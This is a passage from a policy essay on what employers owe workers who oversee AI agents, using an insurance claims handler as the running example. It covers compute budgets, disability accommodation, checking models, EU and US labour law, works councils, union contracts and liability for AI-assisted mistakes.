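Access and use are already uneven. At the end of 2025, Gallup found that 69% of US leaders used AI at work at least a few times a year, compared with 55% of managers and 40% of staff who managed nobody. Part of the gap must come from differences between jobs, since a director writes more reports than a cleaner, but leaders also decide who gets a licence.

Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard surveyed 18,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations that AI could affect, for *The unequal adoption of ChatGPT exacerbates existing inequalities among workers* (2025). Women were 16 percentage points less likely than men to have used ChatGPT for work, and older workers were less likely than younger ones. The survey ended in early 2024, when most people used AI on their own initiative. In a later survey by the same researchers, 83% of workers used AI chatbots where their employer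 encouraged it, compared with 47% where it did not. The gap between women and men was also smaller where employers encouraged use.

Employers do not encourage everyone equally to use AI. In *Women in the Workplace 2025*, by McKinsey and the non-profit LeanIn.Org, 21% of entry-level women said their manager encouraged them to do so, compared with 33% of entry-level men.

Some people may also have good reason to hold back from using AI. In an experiment by Oguz Acar and colleagues, described in *Harvard Business Review* in 2025, 1,026 engineers rated the same code. They judged its author about 9% less competent if they thought AI had helped, and the penalty was larger when they thought the author was a woman. So an equal budget may not lead to equal use. An employer that treats unspent budget as proof that someone doesn't need it will take money from people who are trying to avoid this penalty.

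These studies measure use rather than budgets. Hardly any public data show how compute budgets differ by sex or age, and the company reports describe differences only by role. At Apple, engineers get the most. If most of a company's engineers are men and most of its support staff are women, setting budgets by role will also create a difference by sex, even if no one intends it.

### What discrimination and disability law requires

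The blind handler has the strongest legal claim of anyone here. The Americans with Disabilities Act requires employers with at least 15 staff to provide reasonable accommodation, which can include equipment. The exception is undue hardship, meaning significant difficulty or expense relative to the employer's resources. Britain's Equality Act 2010 requires reasonable adjustments, including auxiliary aids, and EU law requires reasonable accommodation unless the burden is disproportionate.

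Her extra €64 a day comes to about €16,000 a year. A large insurer would struggle to call that an undue hardship, but a small one might not. She has a right to an effective tool but not to the best model on the market, so either insurer could offer her something cheaper that works as well, such as an ordinary program for reading scanned invoices.

US law also limits the choice between more compute and a lower target. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces the act, holds that an employer need not lower a production standard it applies to everyone. The insurer may therefore hold her to 128 claims a day, but it must consider the accommodation she needs to reach that number. A company-wide cap does not excuse the insurer from considering it, because accommodation often means making an exception to a general rule.

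This is the reverse of the religious exemptions from using AI, where the worker asks for less of it.

In the EU, a 1997 directive bars employers from treating part-timers less favourably than comparable full-timers just because they work part time, unless there are objective grounds. The principle applies in proportion to hours where appropriate, so giving someone who works half the hours half the computing budget should be lawful. Leaving part-timers out of the AI scheme altogether would need objective grounds. US federal law has no such general rule.

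A manager who gives men larger budgets because they are men breaks the law almost everywhere. Budgets set by role are harder to challenge. EU law prohibits a neutral rule that puts one sex or age group at a particular disadvantage unless the employer can justify it objectively. US law has a similar concept, called disparate impact, and lets the employer defend a practice as job-related and necessary for the business. An employer that gives programmers more because their agents use more tokens has a decent defence, but that defence would not explain why two jobs with the same needs get different amounts.

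American workers may have to bring such cases themselves. In September 2025, the EEOC stopped pursuing complaints based only on disparate impact, but the law still allows private lawsuits.

### When a cap removes a safety check

Employers increasingly use one AI model to check another. At the insurer, a second model could compare the payment on each claim an agent has settled with the invoice and the policy, and pass doubtful claims to the handler. It would read the file once instead of taking ten steps, so it might cost €0.05 a claim.

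In the earlier example with four agents, the handler caught 0.32 errors an hour when she read a random third of the claims and 0.67 when she read the riskiest third. Suppose the second model picks the riskiest third. Switching it off saves €3 an hour but lets through about 0.35 more errors an hour, which cost over €500 at €1,500 each.

A spending cap can unintentionally lead a team to skip checks on AI-written code, which no sensible manager would choose. GitHub's AI code review, for example, uses the same credits as the agents that write the code. A team running short at the end of the month can save credits by skipping reviews, and a programmer whose target counts finished features has a strong incentive to do so. The insurer should therefore give the checking model its own budget, and when money runs out, the agents should stop before the checker does.

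The second model can't replace the handler's random checks, because it may share the agents' mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Elliot Kim and colleagues found that on one set of test questions, two models gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time when both were wrong. Better models tended to make more similar mistakes, even when different companies had built them.

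Caps also push people towards weaker models. Several companies have pleaded with staff to use less powerful ones, and some have cut off particular models, according to internal messages described in 404 Media's *Companies Are Throttling Employees' AI Use Because It's Too Expensive*. Meta is steering employees away from outside tools such as Claude and towards its own coding assistant, although The Decoder notes that Meta's models are not yet competitive with the best.

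Suppose the insurer switches to a model that costs a fifth as much but makes errors on 4% of claims instead of 2%. At 60 claims an hour, the switch saves €24 an hour. The handler used to check 20 random claims an hour, but letting through no more errors than before now requires about 48 checks. Those take 143 minutes of work, far more than the capacity condition allows one person. The extra checks cost €55 an hour in wages, more than twice what the insurer saves on tokens. If it doesn't hire anyone to do them, the handler is held responsible for the additional errors that get through.

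The cheaper model may be just as good at handling claims for burst pipes. Accenture estimates that only 10–20% of business tasks need a model at or near the frontier, and reports that a telecoms company cut its annual AI spending by 68% by matching models to tasks more carefully. Accenture sells advice on this, but the basic idea is sound, and many people do use an expensive model out of habit. Accenture also counts the risk that one early mistake will spoil all the work after it as a reason to pay for a better model. The insurer can find out whether the cheaper model is good enough by testing it on a few thousand old claims with known correct answers. If the error rate goes up, the budget that records the saving should also include the cost of the extra checking.

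### How strong is this duty?

Fair access is a weaker general duty than the others. An employer can cut the handler's compute budget to zero and still treat her fairly, as long as it lowers her target and lets her settle claims by hand. She may be bored and her skills may fall behind, which could hurt her when she looks for another job. That is a good reason to offer her training and some room to experiment, but it is hard to turn into an entitlement to a particular number of tokens.

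The employer's duty to provide compute is much stronger when a disabled worker needs it to do her job or when it is used to check the agents. The first case is already a legal matter in many countries, and giving the worker a lower target is not always an adequate substitute. In the second case, the compute should be treated as part of oversight time. An insurer that keeps its agents running has to pay for checking them too, either in tokens or in wages.

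An insurer that must save money should therefore first cut its own experiments and stop using its most expensive models on simple claims. Next, it should have its agents prepare fewer claims and lower the targets to match. It should cut the checking model and the blind handler's tools last.

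## Making the duties binding through law, bargaining and liability

An insurer can promise a claims handler time to check her AI agents, a working stop control and a fair compute budget, then drop all three in the next round of cuts. She needs a way to enforce that promise. Employers' duties can rest on a statute, a collective agreement, the threat of a lawsuit or voluntary guidance, and each protects her differently.

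| Instrument | Who can enforce it | How fast it adapts | Whom it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statute | Usually a regulator, sometimes the worker | Over years | Workers outside its definitions |
| Collective agreement | A union or works council | Over months, if both sides agree | Workers who have neither |
| Civil liability | Whoever suffered the loss | Old rules cover new cases at once, but judgments take years | The worker, and anyone whose loss is too small to sue over |
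| Guidance | Nobody | Within weeks, and a new government can withdraw it as fast | Anyone whose employer ignores it |

### The EU's Quality Jobs Act

The European Commission has been preparing a law on working conditions, the Quality Jobs Act, which may include new rules on AI. In July 2026, the Commission named AI at work as one of five priorities and promised a proposal by the end of the year (*Commission opens second-phase consultation on Quality Jobs Act*, 2026). Roxana Mînzatu, a Commission executive vice-president, hoped it would adopt the proposal in early December, according to Aloisi and De Stefano. The European Federation of Building and Woodworkers (EFBWW) reported that the proposal had not appeared by 1 December, when 800 workers rallied outside the Commission's headquarters to demand a strong text.

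There is no clause on human oversight to assess yet. The July announcement referred only to making automated decisions "more transparent and human-centred" and protecting employees from excessive monitoring. Angene (2026), in *The EU Quality Jobs Act*, noted in August that the Commission had not decided between a single directive and several separate laws.

The European Parliament asked for action on AI at work in a resolution of December 2025, but accounts differ on how firmly. *Towards a quality jobs act* (Pape, 2026), a briefing from the Parliament's own research service, describes the resolution as a call for a directive. *EU lawmakers send mixed messages on new rules for AI* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reports that members removed the call for legislation before the vote, after opposition led by the centre-right, and *Algorithmic management at work* (Agence Europe, 2026) reports that the resolution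 left the legal form open. The Commission's reply in March 2026 made no commitments, and a parliamentary source called it "real doublespeak".

The European Parliament's resolution *Digitalisation, artificial intelligence and algorithmic management in the workplace* (2025) calls training essential for the people who oversee these systems day to day, and says workers must have "sufficient time and support" to get to know them. Time for learning a system is useful, but it doesn't cover the daily work of checking the system's output afterwards.

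The claims handler may get little from the act even if it is strong. Nearly all the debate concerns software that manages workers, so a rule on human review would probably help an HR officer who checks dismissals but not a handler whose AI agents settle claims. She would also have to wait years for it. The Commission proposed the Platform Work Directive in December 2021, and national laws were due by December 2026. At that pace, a proposal made now would bind employers around the end of 2031.

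### What employers object to, and what unions answer

European employers object mainly that existing law is enough. BusinessEurope (2026), which represents employers across the EU, lists ten EU laws that govern AI at work, including the GDPR, the AI Act and the Framework Directive on safety. It wants a single guide to these requirements and warns that new ones would slow AI adoption and widen Europe's productivity gap. It calls the Platform Work Directive too prescriptive and rejects it as a model for other employers. In Sweden, Lilliehöök (*Competitiveness and quality jobs go hand in hand?*) asks the Commission to demonstrate a real gap in the law before it legislates.

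That is a reasonable question about AI that manages workers, and the answer is debatable. The laws have a clear gap for workers who run AI, since the claims handler could read all ten and still not know whether she may stop her agents without asking permission.

A second objection is that broad definitions cover harmless software. The German digital industry group Bitkom (2026) points out that large companies have planned shifts by computer for decades, and that rules on algorithms could burden those programs too. It wants the rules to depend on the software's intended use and the severity of possible harm.

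This objection helped to defeat California's SB 7, which Governor Newsom vetoed in October 2025 after business groups led by the California Chamber of Commerce opposed it. He accepted that employers' unregulated use of automated decision systems can harm workers, but objected that the bill would have required notices from businesses using "even the most innocuous tools" and placed overly broad restrictions on how employers could use such systems. SB 947, which he signed a year later, focuses on discipline and dismissal.

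The unions accepted the narrower deal, which leaves the software that scores and ranks workers in use. SmarterArticles' *No Robo Bosses Act* (2026) notes that the state's labour federation sponsored SB 947 and that unions called it a turning point. A New Jersey bill (S4075 in the Senate, A4981 in the Assembly) also addresses human reviewers.

European unions want more than California's unions got. Esther Lynch, general secretary of the European Trade Union Confederation, said in a statement published by industriAll Europe that promising to enforce existing rules or raise awareness "just does not cut it". The confederation wants binding rules based on a principle it calls "human in control". Aloisi and De Stefano write that a system can comply with privacy law and still impose unreasonable targets.

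Bitkom is right about definitions, but a duty to overseers could avoid the problem by applying only where an employer expects a named worker to answer for what an AI system does. Shift-planning software in use since 1995 would fall outside the duty unless someone's job was to catch its mistakes, in which case that person would need time to do so. The cost argument is also weaker here, because an employer that finds oversight too expensive can, where the law allows, run its agents without an overseer and bear the losses.

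### German works councils

BusinessEurope prefers agreements between employers and workers to legislation, because agreements can fit a particular company. Germany has the best-known system for making such agreements hard to avoid. Staff in a workplace with at least five permanent employees can elect a works council, a body separate from the unions. On some subjects the council has a right of co-determination, which means the employer cannot act without its consent.

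Section 87 of the Works Constitution Act includes among those subjects the introduction and use of technical devices designed to monitor employees' behaviour or performance. German courts apply this to any device capable of such monitoring, whatever the employer intends, so the provision covers much office software. It also covers the handler's agents, because they log every approval she gives and how long it took her.

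An insurer with a works council would have to go through these steps:

1. It tells the council about the planned agents in good time and discusses how they will affect the work.
2. The council may bring in an outside expert at the insurer's expense. Since 2021, the law has treated an expert as necessary whenever the council has to assess AI.
3. The two sides negotiate a works agreement, which binds the employer directly.
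4. If they cannot agree, the question goes to a conciliation board with equal numbers from each side and a neutral chair. Its decision replaces the agreement.

The insurer may not switch on the agents until this is finished. If it tries to, the council can ask a labour court to stop it.

The council can veto monitoring, but it has no general veto over how many agents one handler runs. An insurer in a hurry to launch will often negotiate on workload to get the council's agreement on monitoring. The council might accept detailed logs in return for a limit of 16 claims an hour and a rule that managers cannot use the logs for discipline. It also has co-determination rights over measures that carry out safety law, which give it another way to address exhausting workloads.

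In January 2024, the Hamburg labour court refused to stop a company from letting staff use ChatGPT through their own accounts. The company could not see what they did there, so it was not monitoring them and the works council had no veto. Because the veto depends on monitoring, an employer can avoid co-determination by leaving staff to use private accounts. This is worse for security and for the workers, who have to answer for a tool their employer neither pays for nor controls.

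### Three agreements on using AI

The Writers Guild of America won rules on AI after a 148-day strike by film and television writers in 2023. Under its agreement with the studios, a writer could choose to use AI if the company consented, but according to the union's summary, "the company can't require the writer to use AI software". The writers won this right to refuse AI altogether because they could halt production. It goes further than anything the argument from control would justify for a claims handler.

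The journalists' contract at Politico, a news company, requires 60 days' notice of new AI uses that materially affect their jobs, and requires that any AI used in newsgathering "involve human oversight". In 2024 Politico published AI-written live summaries of the Democratic convention and the vice-presidential debate, and offered subscribers a tool that generated policy reports. The union took the company to arbitration and won in late 2025, when the arbitrator found that it had broken both requirements. The oversight wording was specific enough for an arbitrator to rule on, although it had looked vague. Because the union brought the case, no individual journalist had to accuse her own editor.

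The third agreement covers far more people but is much less binding. In 2020 Europe's main employer and union organisations, including BusinessEurope and the ETUC, signed a framework agreement on digitalisation. It states that the "control of humans over machines and artificial intelligence should be guaranteed". The signatories left it to their national members to put this into practice, and a claims handler cannot sue the insurer she works for under the agreement. The ETUC is demanding a "human in control" law, which would make a principle that employers have already accepted in writing legally binding.

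A good clause for the handler would be much more specific than any of these. It would set the number of claims she must check each hour and the minutes allowed for each, and require the insurer to recalculate both within two weeks of adding an agent or receiving a vendor's update. The same document would include her authority to stop the agents and the correction to her monthly target. An arbitrator could check each of these figures against the logs. A parliament would probably not write such a detailed rule for burst-pipe claims, and would be even less likely to revise it twice a year.

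### Does consulting workers cost productivity?

Aloisi and De Stefano report that in an experiment by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) in three German firms, consulting workers preserved the productivity gains from new technology and improved job quality. This is evidence against BusinessEurope's worry that new obligations will hold back innovation, at least where the obligation is to consult workers.

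The experiment covered only three firms, all in a country where managers are used to consulting staff, so it would be risky to predict from it what would happen at a Texan insurer that has never had a union. It also tested consultation, whereas Aloisi and De Stefano want bargaining because they think workers who hear about a system shortly before its installation have no real influence over it. They may be right, but an experiment on consultation cannot show that a veto would do better. A veto might protect workers more but also delay useful tools more.

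Most employers have not got as far as consulting workers. The European Parliament's resolution cites a survey in which fewer than half of people in work said their employer had informed them about the digital technologies it uses, and 18% had received a detailed explanation. More than half of employers and managers said they had informed their staff. Some respondents may have misremembered, or employers may have counted notices that workers did not regard as information, such as a line in a staff newsletter.

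### When the employer pays for an AI-assisted mistake

If the handler's agents refuse a valid claim, the insurer owes the customer the money no matter who was watching the agents, because the customer's contract is with the insurer. If a worker carelessly injures a stranger while doing her job, the employer is usually liable along with her. Lawyers call this vicarious liability.

Companies have argued that an AI system changes this. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a chatbot on the airline's website wrongly told a passenger that he could apply for a bereavement discount after his trip. The airline suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The British Columbia tribunal rejected this argument, which it called remarkable, and ordered the airline to pay about C$650 in damages, plus interest and fees.

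*Mata v. Avianca* (2023) involved workers who should have checked an AI system's output. A New York lawyer used ChatGPT for research, and a colleague signed the resulting court filing, which cited decisions that did not exist. The judge jointly fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000. The court rule behind the fine makes a law firm jointly responsible for its lawyers' violations except in unusual circumstances, but the lawyers remain liable too. That seems right for people who had the authority to refuse to sign and ample time to look up the cases.

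Once the employer has paid, it may want the money back from the worker. Whether it can get it depends on where she works.

| Place | What the employer can recover from a careless worker |
|---|---|
| England | In principle the whole loss, since *Lister v Romford Ice* (1957), though employers and their insurers rarely try |
| Germany | Nothing for slight negligence, a share for ordinary negligence, usually everything for gross negligence or intent |
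| California | Generally nothing for ordinary carelessness, because employers must cover losses that workers incur in doing their jobs |

The German rule fits the argument from control best. German courts reason that the employer organises the work and can insure against its risks. When they divide a loss, they consider how dangerous the task was and how much the worker earned, and the employer has to prove that the worker was at fault. A handler who let a €45,000 payment through because she had 60 requests an hour would probably owe nothing. If she let it through because she spent the afternoon watching football, she might owe a great deal, although courts sometimes reduce a sum that would ruin the worker.

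The insurer can still dismiss her. Liability law decides who bears the loss, but overseers who are blamed usually face warnings, poor ratings or dismissal. She also cannot use liability law to demand more time, because she is not the one who lost money.

It could still help her indirectly, if the prospect of paying for mistakes made the insurer spend more on checks. It does for wrong payments, because the insurer loses its own money, but wrong refusals are different. Suppose the agents refuse 100 valid claims of €1,500 each and only 5% of the customers contest the decision, the share that Cigna expected. The insurer pays out €7,500 and keeps €142,500. An insurer that cared only about money would have no reason to pay a handler to find those errors, so a regulator has to press it to do so.

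### How vendor contracts shift the loss

The insurer may try to recover its losses from the company that supplied its AI agents. Business software contracts commonly cap the vendor's liability at the fees paid over the previous 12 months and exclude indirect losses such as lost profits. If the insurer pays €10,000 a month, the cap is €120,000, or 2% of the €6 million that its agents could lose in one morning.

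The contract may also require human review. OpenAI's terms, for example, have told users to evaluate output for accuracy, with human review where appropriate. This is sensible advice, but it also lets the vendor say, when something goes wrong, that the customer should have checked the output. The customer may then blame the person who was supposed to check it.

A large insurer can negotiate a higher liability cap, notice before each model update, and an obligation to hand over logs after a fault. The notice may matter more to the handler than the cap, because if she knows when the model will change, she can read more files just after the update.

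The EU is limiting vendors' ability to disclaim liability for some kinds of harm. Its new Product Liability Directive treats software as a product, applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, and does not let manufacturers contract out of liability to the people it protects. If an AI braking system fails and a forklift crushes a visitor's foot, he could claim against the maker without proving negligence. But the directive covers only injury to individuals and damage to their property or data, so it does not help an insurer that paid the wrong builder or a customer who lost only money. A second proposal, specifically on AI liability, might have made some other claims easier, but the Commission withdrew it in 2025.

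### The US Labor Department's principles

The US Department of Labor published voluntary guidance on AI and workers' well-being in 2024, but it did not last long. The department issued eight principles in May and added best practices for employers and developers in October. One principle called for governance and human oversight, and others covered worker empowerment, transparency, labour rights and the use of workers' data.

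The principles came out of an executive order by President Biden, which President Trump revoked on his first day back in office in January 2025. The department withdrew its support for them, and nobody has since issued equivalent federal principles on what employers owe workers who use AI. The department's AI literacy framework of February 2026 instead sets out the skills workers should learn, including how to direct AI systems and evaluate their output. A handler trained on it might be better at spotting a wrong payment, but the training wouldn't give her more time to look for one.

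A union can copy voluntary guidance into a contract. A court deciding whether an employer was careless may ask what sensible employers were doing at the time, and published guidance helps to show that. Guidance can also help employers that want to do the right thing but don't know what it is, which probably describes many small firms. But an insurer whose bonus formula penalizes workers for every stop will not change the formula because of voluntary guidance.

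### Which duty belongs in which instrument

The ban on retaliation has to be in a statute because workers need it most when their employer is hostile, and a hostile employer will not sign an agreement that contains it. Workers' authority to stop the agents they run and protection for fault reports have to be in a statute for the same reason. These rules are short and would not need revising each time a vendor releases a new model.

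The statute should set a general duty to provide oversight time, and a collective agreement should set the numbers. A law could require the employer to work out the capacity condition, write it down and show it to the overseer. It could also let a regulator ask for the figures where there is no union to negotiate them. Access limits could be divided between statute and agreement in the same way, since the right payment cap depends on the size of ordinary claims.

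Compute budgets are best left to bargaining and existing disability law, because a number of tokens set by statute would probably be out of date before it took effect.

### Small firms, contractors and staff abroad

Small and medium-sized firms make up 99% of businesses in the EU, by the European Parliament's count, and employers' groups often cite them when opposing new rules. A firm of six people that runs one agent cannot set up an independent team to investigate near misses, but it can tell its bookkeeper that she may stop the agent and will not be punished for it. Lawmakers could exempt small firms from the paperwork and keep the protections. Small firms also need more help with vendors, because they have to accept the vendor's standard contract.

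Laws that protect only employees do not cover contractors. If a freelance handler stops the agents, the insurer can stop sending her work instead of dismissing her. She may also be unable to bargain collectively. US competition law generally prevents independent contractors from negotiating their pay together, while the EU has let many self-employed people without staff do so since 2022. A statute on oversight should therefore protect anyone whom a company expects to check its AI system, whatever their employment status.

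The hardest case is one where an insurer in Munich hires a supplier in Manila to check its AI agents' work. The works council represents only the staff in Germany. The AI Act can apply to companies outside the EU if people in the EU use the system's output, but only its high-risk rules cover an overseer's authority. Whether the supplier may fire the overseer depends on Philippine law.

The EFBWW and two other EU trade union federations want the Quality Jobs Act to make every company in a subcontracting chain liable for how workers are treated, which might help in cases like this. They have building sites, farms and lorries in mind. BusinessEurope opposes the idea because of the cost of insuring against other firms' failures. The case for it is fairly strong when the company at the top sets the pace. Suppose the checker in Manila costs her employer €8 an hour and a proper check takes three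 minutes. She can do 20 an hour, so each check costs €0.40. If an insurer pays the supplier €0.20 a claim, that covers only 90 seconds of her time per claim, even if the insurer's contract promises careful human review.
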